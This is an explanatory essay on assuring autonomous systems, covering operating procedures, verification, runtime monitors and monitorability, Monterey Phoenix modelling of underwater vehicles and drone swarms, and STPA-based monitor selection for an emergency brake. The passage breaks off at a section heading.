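# Operating procedures for autonomous systems, and how to decide what must be monitored while they run

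## Procedures, monitors and the choice between them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. This definition comes from Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues' *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), which adds that the boundary is blurred, because a robot may choose its own path while a remote operator sets the destination. The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) separates "autonomous" from "automatic" in its *Body of Knowledge definitions*. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is automatic. The word "autonomous" suits a system that has a huge range of options and works in an open environment, such as a public road, with real uncertainty about what is happening and what to do about it.

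That openness makes undesirable behaviour hard to prevent in such systems. An undesirable behaviour is anything the system can do that causes harm, breaks a rule or defeats the mission, and it can occur even when every part is working. Sometimes engineers can design the behaviour out, or users can follow rules that prevent it. Failing that, a monitor can check the system while it runs and trigger a response when something starts to go wrong. These safeguards differ in cost and in how they fail, so someone has to decide which one to use for each behaviour.

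A small drone is enough to show most of the problem. Suppose it photographs power lines, finds its own way along them and flies home by itself, and suppose it must land with at least 20% of its battery left. A full battery lasts 25 minutes, so each minute in the air costs 4%. The drone moves through the air at 15 metres a second. (The drone is invented, and so are its figures.)

### Rules for the people who use it

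An operating procedure is a written rule for how people deploy, supervise, limit and stop an autonomous system, such as "Recall the drone when its battery falls to 48%." Armed forces write many such rules and classify them as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). The U.S. Army's *ADP 1-01* (2019), a manual explaining doctrine, defines each term. A tactic is "the employment and ordered arrangement of forces in relation to each other", for instance an advance with a security force ahead of a main body. A technique is a way of carrying out a task that soldiers adapt to the situation. The manual's example is bounding overwatch, in which one group moves while another covers it. A procedure is a series of steps that soldiers complete in the same order and the same way every time, such as the nine-line message that requests a medical evacuation.

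For the drone crew, a tactic would be to keep a second drone charged at the pad while the first is out. A technique would be to fly out into the wind so that it helps on the way home, and a sensible crew drops this when the power line runs the other way. A procedure would be to press recall at 48% battery, check that the drone has turned, and then clear the pad.

The Army treats tactics and techniques as descriptive and procedures as prescriptive. The everyday phrase "operating procedure" covers all three, but the distinction matters to anyone writing a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can rely only on steps the crew will take every time, which means procedures in the strict sense. But procedures are rigid, because soldiers carry them out whatever the circumstances, including some the writer never thought of.

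Rules also make sense only within an operating context, the set of conditions (place, weather, traffic, tasks, people) for which someone has judged the system safe. For road vehicles, this is usually called the operational design domain. At the "high" level of Fisher and colleagues' scale of autonomy, the system performs all its planned functions in certain circumstances, for example within a certain area, and the operator may safely leave it alone in those circumstances. Say the drone's context is dry weather, wind of no more than 5 metres a second, and a distance of no more than 2.4 kilometres from the pad.

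The crew uses a procedure to keep the drone within that context. Before take-off, someone reads the wind gauge at the pad, and if the wind is above 5 metres a second, the drone does not take off. But the gauge is two metres off the ground and the drone works at eighty. If the wind is 4 metres a second at the gauge and 9 at the drone's working height, the crew can follow the procedure and still fly the drone outside its context.

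### What engineers can establish before the first flight

Design-time assurance is evidence, gathered before use, that a behaviour will not occur. Most of it is verification, which checks a system against its specification. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes verification from validation, which checks that the product serves its purpose. A drone verified to keep a 20% battery reserve can still crash if that reserve is too small for a freezing morning.

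Testing means running the system and observing what happens. It requires no theory of how the drone works inside, but each test shows only that a particular drone landed with 23% of its charge left on a particular day. Ten wind speeds, eight wind directions, ten temperatures, twenty distances and five battery ages make 80,000 combinations. At 25 minutes each, flying them one after another would take almost four years. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) calls exhaustive offline testing an impossible task for adaptive software with a nearly infinite number of states.

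Simulation is quicker, and even a crude one can work well. Luckcuck cites work by Sotiropoulos and colleagues on 33 bugs that occurred during a robot's field test. All but one also appeared in a low-fidelity simulation. This is encouraging, but the bugs were already known from the field, so it is weaker evidence that the simulation would have found them first.

In model checking, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a program searches every state the model can reach for a run that breaks a stated property. This is more thorough than testing, which only samples behaviour, but it covers only what is in the model. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) warns that a model with deliberate gaps may include runs that could never happen in reality, which makes the verdict misleading. The opposite error, where the model leaves out something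 that can happen in reality, is the dangerous one for safety. Luckcuck calls the difference between model and reality the "reality gap" and considers the operating environment arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems.

A proof derives the property by logic for all values at once, and the proof for the drone takes only a few lines. If the drone is within 2,400 metres of the pad and makes at least 10 metres a second over the ground, it reaches the pad within four minutes. With one more minute allowed for descent and landing, the return uses 20% of the battery at 4% a minute, so a drone that turns for home with 40% or more lands with its reserve intact. The proof is valid and covers infinitely many distances and speeds, but it does not apply to a drone making 6 metres a second into a headwind, because it assumes a speed of at least 10.

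*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) examines a case that rests on one assumption of this sort. A delivery robot in a simulated lane heads towards a moving obstacle. It treats a collision as possible once the gap has shrunk to the sum of three distances: what the robot needs to stop, what the obstacle can cover in that time at its assumed top speed, and a buffer that the researchers set by experiment. They used a model checker to confirm that the robot has always stopped by the time the obstacle is next to it.

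The result depends on the assumed top speed. In their example, the design assumes a limit of 0.2 and the true limit is 0.15, so the property holds. Later the true limit rises to 0.25, and a robot that still relies on the old figure can brake too late. They propose a monitor that compares sensor readings with the figure used in verification and puts the robot into a safe state if the two are inconsistent. The model checker's result stays valid as long as the monitor detects no inconsistency. A drone could use the same kind of monitor for its ground speed.

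How much has to wait until run time? Clark and colleagues reproduce a list of certification problems in aviation that, in their words, were "identified as only solvable at run time". They credit it to a 2008 technical report by Lael Rudd and Herb Hecht, *Certification Techniques for Advanced Flight Critical Systems*. It has five entries:

- unanticipated interactions with vehicles
- unanticipated interactions with anything else outside the system
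- decisions about managing the mission or battle that have flight-critical consequences
- system modes that nobody has tested
- control by autonomous decision-making

Clark and colleagues pass the list on without the reasoning behind it, and parts of it look too strong. Engineers can test an untested mode or delete it, and model checking may well be able to verify autonomous decisions in a small, closed setting. The entries on unanticipated interactions are much harder to dispute. Nobody can write a monitor for an event that nobody anticipated, but an engineer can monitor the quantity that such an event would disturb. If the drone continually compares the charge left with the charge needed to get home, it will detect the effects of headwinds, ice on the propellers or a camera heavier than the one in the manual without a separate rule for each.

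### What a monitor can report

A run-time monitor observes a system in use and reports when a stated condition no longer holds. An on-board monitor runs in the system itself, and a fleet monitor pools data from many systems. The trigger is the measured value or event at which the monitor calls for a response. For a drone, the response may be to warn the crew, land immediately or withdraw every drone of that type. In run-time assurance designs, a trusted monitor transfers control to a trusted recovery function. A false alarm occurs when the trigger is reached but no response was needed.

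Model checking covers all runs of a model, whereas a monitor checks only what has happened so far in one run of the real system. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) defines a monitor as a function that takes a finite trace (the sequence of events so far) and returns one of three verdicts. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, false if every possible continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise. Because a verdict of true or false must hold for every continuation, later events cannot overturn it.

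Take the rule that the drone is never below its reserve in the air. The moment the battery reads 19% in flight, the verdict is false, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. Until then the verdict is undecided, however healthy the battery, because the next minute might break the rule. (For a single flight the matter closes on landing. The theory deals with systems that run indefinitely.)

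"The drone will eventually return" is the opposite case, because a landing makes it true but nothing in the trace can make it false. Suppose the drone has been gone for an hour on a battery that lasts 25 minutes. Anyone standing at the pad can tell that it is not coming back, but only because they know about batteries, which the sentence doesn't mention. From the trace alone, a return is always still possible. Bollig's version of monitoring lets the observer reason from a model of the system as well as from the trace, so an observer whose model includes the battery can rule out a return. The verdict is then only as good as the model, which is the same difficulty as before.

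*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a finer scale that splits "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". On that scale, the reserve rule is presumably true as long as the drone has kept it, and the return requirement is presumably false until the drone has landed. A crew would find these answers more useful than "undecided", but neither is conclusive.

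For some properties, a monitor will never reach a verdict. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "every request is eventually granted". Any finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies this property or in a way that violates it, so monitoring it is futile. The drone has a rule like this if the crew writes "after every recall, the drone eventually lands" and means it for the drone's whole working life. Each landing satisfies the rule for one recall, but the drone could still fail to land after a later one.

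A property is strongly monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that yields true or false, and weakly monitorable if at least one trace does. The reserve rule and the single return are strongly monitorable, while the recall rule is not even weakly monitorable. An example of a property that is weakly but not strongly monitorable is "either this is a single inspection and the drone eventually lands, or it is a standing patrol and the drone returns to the charger repeatedly forever." The monitor can reach a verdict on a single inspection, but never once a patrol has begun. Ferrando and Cardoso still think such properties are worth monitoring, provided that the monitor can detect when a verdict has become impossible and shut down, which frees memory and computing power on a small machine. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) likewise presents weak monitorability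 as a notion for properties that fail the stricter tests but are still useful to monitor.

Adding a deadline usually solves this problem, though. Grosen and colleagues show that the passage of time alone can turn an undecided verdict into a definite one. If the rule is "After every recall, the drone lands within six minutes", the verdict becomes false once six minutes pass without a landing. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose control program had to wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes. They write that monitoring this rule might have saved lives. They also prove that an algorithm can determine in advance whether a timed property is monitorable if the engineer has written it as a deterministic timed automaton (a state machine with clocks and no ambiguity about the next step). They prove that no such algorithm exists for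 nondeterministic timed automata.

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor receives every event that matters, but often it does not. Bollig works through some tiny artificial systems, each of which can suffer an error that the observer cannot detect directly. In one, a visible signal always appears two steps after the error, so a monitor catches it with a fixed delay. In another, the signal always appears eventually, but there is no limit on the delay. In yet another, faulty and healthy runs look identical forever, so no monitor can tell them apart. A damaged battery cell could fit any of these cases. The crew can manage the problem if the voltage sags two readings later, but if the delay is unpredictable, the aircraft may be over a motorway when the sag appears.

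The monitor can also fail. In *Scientific Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby recounts a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. The aircraft had two fuel control monitoring computers, which compared their status so that the healthier one would supply the data. Both had fault indications. The one judged healthier could not send data to the rest of the aircraft, and the backup systems did not take over because the computers had not both reported failure. The crew discovered how little fuel they had only after engine trouble, and landed in Amsterdam. In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) argues that on-board systems that guard against rare events must work correctly when needed and must not introduce new malfunctions in the meantime.

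### Time to respond

A monitor that reports a breach of the reserve at 19% is right, and useless. Clark and colleagues therefore separate the property that engineers want to assure from the property that they monitor. The monitored one has to fail first, while there is still time to save the other. They knew of no general technique for deriving one from the other, so engineers have to work it out case by case. The condition to meet is simple enough:

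time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to recover < time to harm

Clark and colleagues state a stricter version for systems with a trusted backup controller. It covers every state the system could reach from its present state under the unproven controller in the time it takes to switch over. All of those states must lie inside the region from which the backup can still reach safety. If any lies outside, the system must switch immediately.

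The worst position that the operating context allows for the drone is 2.4 kilometres out with a headwind of 5 metres a second. Recovery from there takes five minutes, as in the proof above. The battery reports every 10 seconds, and the monitor waits for three low readings in a row to avoid a false alarm from one bad reading, so detection takes up to 30 seconds. A crew member then needs 20 seconds to decide, and the drone needs 10 seconds to break off and turn, which brings the total to up to six minutes. "Harm" here means reaching 20% battery in the air. The battery takes exactly six minutes to fall from 44% to 20%, so a trigger at 44% would leave no margin. A trigger at 48% gives the crew seven minutes.

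| Trigger at 48% | Time needed | Time to harm | Charge on landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind at the permitted limit | 6 min | 7 min | 24% |
| Headwind of 9 m/s | 8 min 40 s | 7 min | 13% |
| Permitted wind, crew takes 2 min to decide | 7 min 40 s | 7 min | 17% |
| Headwind of 9 m/s, range cut to 1.2 km | 5 min 20 s | 7 min | 27% |

The strong headwind makes a trigger that looked generous inadequate, even with every component working. A better monitor would calculate the trigger from distance and measured ground speed. The slow crew member is a different problem, because someone who has to answer within 20 seconds, and who may also be driving the truck, will sometimes fail to do so. The fix is to have the drone turn for home unless somebody objects.

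The crew could instead raise the trigger to 62%, which covers the strong wind and the slow decision together. But this cuts the time for flying out and taking photographs from 13 minutes to nine and a half on every flight, and on a calm day with an alert crew the earlier recall is a false alarm. Clark and colleagues describe the general trade-off between false positives, which cause unnecessary switches, and false negatives, which block needed recoveries.

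Some harms happen too quickly for any trigger to prevent them. If a cell fails and the charge drops from 70% to almost nothing in 20 seconds, it will be too late to get home by the time three readings confirm the drop. An emergency descent on the spot might still work over a field.

### Four questions to ask of any undesirable behaviour

None of these works gives a complete rule for choosing between design, procedure and monitor, but together they can be reduced to four questions, asked in order.

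1. Can design exclude the behaviour throughout the operating context? Tests, model checks and proofs count only as far as their assumptions hold, and the edges of the context are the place to look for trouble.
2. Can a procedure exclude it, and can people follow that procedure? The wind rule fails because the crew can obey it perfectly and still send the drone into a gale. A recall that needs an answer in 20 seconds fails because sooner or later someone will be slow.
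3. If not, does the behaviour depend on something observable in use? The condition also has to be one that a finite trace can break, which usually means adding a deadline.
4. Does detection leave time to respond? Detecting, deciding, acting and recovering all have to fit in before the harm, in the worst conditions that the context allows.

If nothing observable gives warning, or the warning comes too late, a monitor cannot assure the behaviour, and the operator must restrict the use or refuse it. The operator can halve the drone's range to allow for the headwind, and keep the drone away from the motorway in case the battery cell collapses.

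## Two underwater vehicles on a search mission: finding gaps in the procedure by modelling

Those four questions help only with behaviour that somebody has already thought of. Engineers can write sensible rules for each of two machines and still overlook something the machines will do together. In *Exposing Bad Behavior in Operational Systems*, Philips (2024) describes such a case from the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School. He modelled two uncrewed underwater vehicles on a search mission and found that the loss of one could lead directly to the loss of the other, because nobody had decided what a vehicle should do when its partner stops communicating.

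The ships in the scenario are invented. A survey ship from "Country X" has appeared near an undersea data cable. A US Navy vessel launches two underwater vehicles to search the area and then leaves to intercept the survey ship. Until another Navy vessel picks them up, the vehicles are on their own. The mission has six steps:

1. The first vessel launches both vehicles.
2. They travel along the cable to the search area.
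3. Each vehicle surveys its own part of the area.
4. They meet at a rendezvous to exchange information, then go on to pin down the position of any targets they have detected.
5. They leave the cable and head for the recovery vessel.
6. The recovery vessel takes them aboard.

Philips lists four actors: the pair of vehicles, which is the system he wants to understand; the commander, who assigns the mission and receives the results; the vessel, which supports launch and recovery; and the environment, which contains the targets and supplies position information. Most of the modelling concerns interactions between the two vehicles and the environment.

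### From a description to every possible trace

Philips used Monterey Phoenix, a behaviour-modelling language and tool that Mikhail Auguston developed at the school. The modeller describes what each actor might do, and the tool generates every event trace the description allows. An event trace is one possible ordered history of what the system, its users and its surroundings do.

An event can be any activity, such as a launch, a collision or an order from the commander. The Naval Postgraduate School's *About* page for the tool lists two basic relations between events, precedence (one event comes before another) and inclusion (one event is part of a larger one). Revill (2016), in *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes*, illustrates both with a message. The event "send" includes preparing the message and sending it, and sending precedes receiving.

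The user describes each actor separately, as a sequence of events with branches. A branch can contain alternatives (the vehicle detects the object or misses it) or an optional event. A loop lets an event happen several times, and an unordered set holds events that may happen at the same time.

The tool then combines every history of one actor with every history of the others. In a small example from Philips, one system has five possible outcomes and another has three, which makes 15 combinations. He then adds two interactions between the systems, which leaves only five.

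Revill's model of an air duel illustrates why interactions remove so many traces. A blue drone and a red drone each take one shot, which hits or misses, and each drone ends up destroyed or back at base. That gives four traces per drone and 16 combinations, many of them impossible, such as blue missing and red being destroyed. Revill's interaction constraints pair each hit by one drone with the destruction of the other. The two shots therefore determine which drones survive, and only four combinations remain: both drones survive, both are destroyed, only blue survives, or only red does.

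A loop without a limit would produce infinitely many traces, so the user sets a scope, which is the maximum number of times any loop may run. The tool then generates every trace up to that limit. A loop also sets the size of Revill's swarm, so a scope of two allows up to two drones on each side.

The number of traces can rise very quickly with scope, but constraints limit it. Giammarco (2018), in *Practical Modeling Concepts for Engineering Emergence in Systems of Systems*, reports a model that had 224 scenarios at scope three, but only six after she added the interaction constraints.

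She nevertheless advises modellers to start with loose interactions and tighten them later, because a constraint added too early can remove a trace they needed to see. In a model of a duel, for example, a trace in which the red drone goes down although blue missed seems wrong, but it is possible if the drone flew into a hillside. *Acquisition Decision Support with Monterey Phoenix* (Giammarco, 2022) applies this approach to search-and-rescue operations for a competition called Aquaticus. The loosely constrained model had two traces containing three violations of the game's rules that nobody had expected. After corrections, the final model had eight traces, all valid.

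### How the second vehicle is lost

The underwater mission still has 4,617 outcomes after pruning. Philips removed outcomes that were illogical, would distract from the analysis, or fell outside the context of the mission. Removing the illogical outcomes is safe if the logic is right. The other two kinds of pruning depend on judgement, and either could remove a real failure.

Nobody can study thousands of diagrams with equal care. Philips picked out a bad outcome, the loss of both vehicles, and looked inside the models of the individual tasks for a cause. He found this sequence:

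1. Vehicle 1 starts its survey in the northern part of the area, heading south.
2. Vehicle 2 continues to the southern part and surveys it heading north.
3. Vehicle 1 hits an object that it has not detected and goes dead in the water.
4. Vehicle 2 finishes its own survey, goes to the rendezvous and hears nothing from vehicle 1.
5. Vehicle 2 treats the northern survey as incomplete, goes to the southern edge of the search area and heads north.
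6. Vehicle 2 hits the same object.

Philips also shows the failure with the vehicles' roles exchanged, so it does not depend on which of them is lost first.

The first collision is a failure of detection, and better sonar might prevent it. The second results from a gap in the requirements. The rendezvous was a recent addition, and the requirements covered what the vehicles should do when they met, but not what one should do if it never heard from the other. Going back over the partner's area is a reasonable way to fill that gap, but it sends the surviving vehicle towards the place where its partner has just been wrecked. As Philips points out, a model of a single vehicle could not have shown this.

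He offered the Navy programme a choice of two rules, under which the surviving vehicle would give priority either to a complete survey of the area or to identifying targets. The programme chose the complete survey.

This choice closes the gap in the procedure but doesn't remove the danger, since vehicle 2 was completing the survey when it hit the object. Giving priority to identification could have kept it out of its partner's area, but would have left part of the cable unsearched. That may well be unacceptable on a mission to find out whether someone has interfered with a cable. If completing the survey takes priority, the programme needs another way to keep the second vehicle away from the object. Philips suggests offsetting the survey tracks, so that a vehicle taking over an area does not follow its partner's path.

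### What the discovery was worth

Developing and verifying the models took four weeks and cost $30,000. A modeller and a subject-matter expert then spent a week analysing the results and finding the problem. This analysis cost another $6,000. For a 24-hour search by two vehicles, Philips estimates a 0.7% chance of a catastrophic collision and a 50% chance that the second vehicle's track passes close enough to hit the same object. Philips puts the replacement cost at $1.5 million.

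If 0.7% is the chance per mission that a first vehicle hits something, and $1.5 million is the price of one vehicle, the expected loss from the second collision is:

0.7% × 50% × $1.5 million = $5,250 per mission

On those assumptions, a fix that always prevented the second collision would pay for the week of analysis by the second mission and for the whole $36,000 by the seventh. If 0.7% applies to each vehicle separately, the expected loss is about twice as high, and the fix would cover the $36,000 by the fourth mission. Offset tracks would probably save less. If they cut the chance of overlap from 50% to 10%, they would save $4,200 a mission and cover the $36,000 by the ninth. The first collision would still cost an expected $10,500 a mission, because a rule about silent partners does not affect it.

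The calculation leaves out the failure of the search, which may matter more than the hardware. It also leaves out the chance that someone else finds the wreck. Philips notes that China, Russia and Iran have all captured, tampered with or destroyed American uncrewed systems.

Sea trials would probably have missed the problem, whereas the model contains the trace however rare it is. On the same figures, both vehicles would be lost in this way on about one mission in 286, so there would be roughly a 7% chance of it happening even once in 20 trial missions.

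However, this is thin evidence that modelling saves money, because Philips calculates the saving from figures he gives without support for the collision risk and the chance of overlap. He acknowledges that little better evidence exists. In a review of 847 papers on model-based systems engineering (designing systems around a shared formal model instead of documents), 360 mentioned its potential and two reported a measured result.

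### Seven failures in a rescue swarm

Revill's thesis applies the same tool to a swarm of small fixed-wing drones searching for people in distress. In the basic model, an operator launches the swarm, the drones search for and track objects, the operator judges whether each object is a real target, and the drones return home. Revill then added seven failures, each with a failsafe behaviour for the drone. The table below lists them in his order of priority, starting with those that may end in a deliberate crash. The last column is an inference from his descriptions.

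| Failure | Failsafe behaviour | What someone or something must detect in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction of a control surface, such as a rudder | Reboot its controller, then move the surface through its full range. Fly home if either works, otherwise crash under control | Whether the surface responds |
| Autopilot failure | Take manual control and fly home, otherwise crash under control | Departure from the planned route |
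| Loss of GPS | Try to reconnect for 20 seconds. Fly home if that works, otherwise cut the throttle | Loss of signal, and time since |
| Exit from the permitted area | Take manual control and fly home, otherwise cut the throttle | Position |
| Loss of link to the ground station | Try to reconnect for two minutes. Resume the search if that works, otherwise land | Loss of contact, and time since |
| Loss of link to the camera or other payload | Reboot the payload controller. Resume the search if that works, otherwise fly home, or land if the ground link has gone too | State of both links |
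| Fuel unexpectedly low | Fly home if enough remains, otherwise land | Fuel left, and distance home |

Revill put these seven failures into the model himself, rather than discovering them with the tool. He did learn about the failsafes from the traces, including the one for low fuel. At first, a drone that ran low on fuel flew home or landed. Stepping through the traces, Revill noticed a drone turning for home just after it had found a possible target. The model contained no error, but in a real rescue this could mean abandoning someone in the sea to save a small aircraft.

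He added two alternatives. In the first, which he calls sacrifice, the drone looks again before leaving, and if it finds a person, the operator may let it keep tracking them until its fuel runs out. In the second, relief, the nearest drone takes over and the drone low on fuel goes home. Relief also changes the trigger, because the drone must call for help while it still has enough fuel to wait for its replacement. Revill notes that the fuel calculation would have to include the constantly changing distance to the nearest drone.

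Another problem appeared only when Revill combined the separate models. After leaving the permitted area, a drone cleared its old waypoints before flying home, because a faulty waypoint might have sent it off course. But after losing its payload, it flew home without clearing them. He replaced both versions with a single return procedure that always clears the waypoints.

However, Revill found that the effects of failures were extremely difficult to inspect in the combined model, which included every failure, and he concluded that the tool was more powerful when he modelled failures separately. Separate models have a drawback, because some failures interfere with each other. A drone that has lost GPS has no reliable position to compare with the boundary, so it may leave the permitted area without triggering the failsafe for leaving it. An engineer who studies the two failures separately can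 approve both failsafes and miss this problem.

### Design, rule or monitor

A bad trace shows that something can go wrong, but someone still has to choose the safeguard. Philips turns one trace into a rule and suggests a change to the tracks. Revill assigns failsafes to failures and describes status checks that a drone would repeat regularly throughout its flight. Neither sorts traces by the safeguard they need, but their examples suggest a way to do it.

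The first choice is still to exclude a trace by design. In Monterey Phoenix, this corresponds to adding a constraint that deletes the trace, which Giammarco compares to pruning a plant. However, a constraint in a model is only a requirement for the real system. If a constraint in the model keeps a vehicle out of its partner's track, the tool will stop generating collisions there, but the real vehicle will be just as likely to collide until somebody changes its navigation.

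For the remaining traces, it is useful to compare histories that the machine cannot tell apart when it has to act. If the same next step is right in all of them, a rule is enough. In Revill's return procedure, for example, clearing the old waypoints is right whether they are faulty or harmless, so the drone does not need to check which.

No fixed rule can always be right when situations that look the same to a vehicle call for different responses. If vehicle 2 receives no signal from vehicle 1 at the rendezvous, vehicle 1 may have hit something, and vehicle 2 should search the rest of the northern area while keeping clear of the wreck. Vehicle 1 may instead have finished its survey but lost communications, in which case there is nothing to repeat. Or it may only be late, and vehicle 2 should wait. The programme's rule prescribes the same response in all three cases. To do better, vehicle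 2 needs to monitor vehicle 1 during the mission for information that distinguishes these cases.

Regular status messages would provide some of it. Suppose, for illustration, that vehicle 1 travels at 1.5 metres a second and reports its position every ten minutes. If it hits something and goes silent, the object is somewhere in the 900 metres of track after its last reported position. Vehicle 2 can leave that stretch until last or skip it. A final "survey complete" message would prevent the needless repeat. Underwater communication is unreliable, so one missing message would still prove little, but several in a row would be fair evidence of trouble.

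Even the simple rule needs a modest monitor. Philips asks what vehicle 2 should do if it *never* hears from vehicle 1. Like the drone's recall rule, this condition needs a deadline, so vehicle 2 needs a clock and somebody has to choose how long it waits.

A monitor that relied on Vehicle 1's own sensor would not warn of the first collision, because the vehicle hits an object that the sensor failed to detect. Unless the vehicle carries a second sensor of a different type, the operator can only accept the 0.7% risk or keep the vehicles out of cluttered water.

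### How much a small model can miss

All of this depends on the traces the tool generates, and it generates them only up to the chosen scope. The argument for stopping at a small scope is the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most errors show up in small examples. The Naval Postgraduate School credits the hypothesis to Daniel Jackson's book *Software Abstractions* and reports that users have found many important errors at scopes of one, two or three.

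That record can't settle the question, because anyone who checks only small scopes will find only the errors that appear there. Revill describes a more direct test from Giammarco's 2012 doctoral dissertation. She used a different tool, the Alloy Analyzer, to check a model at scopes from 3 to 20 and found no behaviour at 20 that was absent at 3. This supports the hypothesis, but only for one model. Revill goes too far when he concludes from the hypothesis that *all* failure patterns should appear at or around scope three, since it covers only most errors. Giammarco and Auguston also supervised Revill's thesis, and Philips works at the same school, so nearly all of this evidence comes from people with ties to the tool.

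The underwater mission fits the hypothesis well because the failure doesn't show up with one vehicle but does with two. A third vehicle could also be affected, but it would add no new kind of mistake. A mission whose recovery vessel had room for only three vehicles would not fit, because the failure would first appear with a fourth, and an engineer who stopped at scope three would miss it. Engineers can reduce this risk by looking for fixed capacities in the system, such as berths, radio channels or operators, and setting the scope at least one higher.

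A larger scope doesn't help with distance and time, because a trace records mainly the order of events. The order "vehicle 1 collides, vehicle 2 heads north, vehicle 2 collides" is possible, but whether it happens depends on how far apart the tracks are. Philips had to supply the 50% separately. Revill's rule for lost GPS has the same limitation. The model has an event for "longer than 20 seconds", followed by a controlled crash. At its cruising speed of 18 metres a second, the drone covers 360 metres in 20 seconds. This is harmless over open sea but may not be beside a town, and the trace is identical in both places.

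In Monterey Phoenix, users can attach times, costs and probabilities to events as well as put them in order, but someone has to find those numbers. In one of her projects, Giammarco used notional probabilities instead of ones based on experience or historical data, and left further testing on a real system to future work.

Modellers also make simple mistakes. In the appendix to Revill's thesis, the separate model for lost GPS lacks the vertical bar that should make failed and successful reconnection alternatives. Without the bar, the language treats them as consecutive events, so the printed model allows a drone to fail to reconnect, crash, reconnect successfully and fly home. The combined model has the bar in the right place. An error this absurd is easy to spot in a trace, so traces are worth reading, but a mistake that produced a plausible sequence of events would be much harder to catch.

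Omissions are worse because a reader has no text in which to spot them. In Revill's code for the relief option, a drone requests relief, the nearest drone arrives, and the first drone then checks its fuel. The code has no branch in which the nearest drone fails to arrive. Philips found the same gap underwater, where one machine waits for another and nobody has specified what happens if it doesn't come. The tool could immediately generate a trace of this failure if the code included a branch for it. Revill lists the behaviour of the relieving drone as a subject for further work.

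Giammarco describes her method as a systematic search for "unknown unknown" behaviours. That is fair for unexpected combinations of events that somebody has written into the model, but too generous for events that nobody has written down. Revill gives an example of the latter from a 2010 military exercise called Crimson Viper. A small Wasp drone was demonstrating a search-and-track mission to senior officials from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, when a hawk tracked it, attacked it and disabled it. (One of the officials liked the idea and started a project to train falcons against drones.)

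To generate that trace, a modeller would have had to include wildlife as an actor. Revill suggests that even a general "environment" event at a critical step might prompt an expert to think of a specific danger, but this depends on the right expert taking part. A hazard analysis has an advantage here because it starts from the harm and works back to its causes, so analysts can list "something hits the drone in flight" before anyone has thought of a hawk.

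## Emergency braking and a factory robot: choosing monitors from a hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas describe in the *STPA handbook* (2018), is a hazard analysis method that works back from the harm. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or machine gives an order that is wrong for the situation or fails to give one that is needed.

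*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to a simulated emergency brake and used the results to decide what to monitor and where. In the paper's model, software combines radar and camera readings to estimate the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead, which may be a car or a pedestrian. As the gap shrinks, the brake controller warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, then fully. It also sends a status signal to the speed controller, which should release the throttle whenever the brake is on.

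The analysis has five steps:

1. List the losses to prevent. For the brake, these include death or injury in a collision and damage to property.
2. List the hazards, which are conditions that can lead to a loss, such as an unsafe distance to the object ahead. Each hazard implies a constraint, in this case that the car must always keep a safe distance.
3. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom. The driver is at the top, the brake and speed controllers are in the middle, and the mechanical parts are at the bottom.
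4. Go through each order and identify unsafe control actions, meaning the ways in which giving or withholding the order could cause a hazard.
5. For each unsafe control action, write scenarios that explain how it could happen.

Fixed prompts guide the search for unsafe control actions:

| Prompt | Example for the braking signal |
|---|---|
| Order not given | The controller does not brake although a collision is imminent |
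| Order given when it causes a hazard | The controller brakes although the object is at a safe distance |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller brakes after the gap has become smaller than the safe distance |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brake while a collision is still imminent |

### From late braking to a monitor

Late braking, like a breach of the drone's battery reserve, is no use as a trigger, because by then it may be too late to respond. The scenarios include earlier signs. In one, messages are delayed on the CAN bus, the network that connects the car's components, so the distance and speed readings reach the brake controller late and it calculates the time to collision from old data.

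An invented example shows how much delay the car can tolerate. Suppose it approaches a stationary object at 15 metres a second and can brake at 7.5 metres a second squared. It needs 2 seconds and 15 metres to stop. Gautham and colleagues require the car to be slowing down once the time to collision is shorter than the stopping time. That happens 30 metres from the object, so a car that brakes on time stops with 15 metres to spare. Their simulation treats 2.4 metres as the smallest safe gap, which leaves 12.6 metres for delay. At 15 metres a second, the car covers that distance in 0.84 seconds, so this is the longest delay it can tolerate.

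The monitor for this scenario checks the time between consecutive messages on the network link that connects the brake controller to the software that combines the sensor readings. In this context, the car is approaching an object and the controller assumes its readings are current. Gautham and colleagues represent the permitted interval with a symbol rather than a number. In the example, a limit of 0.2 seconds would leave about 0.6 of the 0.84 seconds for a backup to apply the brakes.

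This monitor cannot detect a constant delay, a weakness they do not discuss. If every message is one second late from the start, the messages still arrive at regular intervals, so the monitor reports nothing. Comparing each message's timestamp with its arrival time would catch the delay, provided the clocks agree.

It also doesn't help when braking is late for another reason. Gautham and colleagues point out that braking early enough for a dry road may be too late on snow. If snow reduces the example car's deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 45 metres to stop. A controller that still assumes a dry road starts braking 30 metres from the object and hits it, even though every message arrived on time. Preventing this requires an estimate of the road's grip, or a rule that keeps the car off snow. A single unsafe control action can therefore need several monitors, or a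 monitor and an operating procedure.

### What each level of monitor caught

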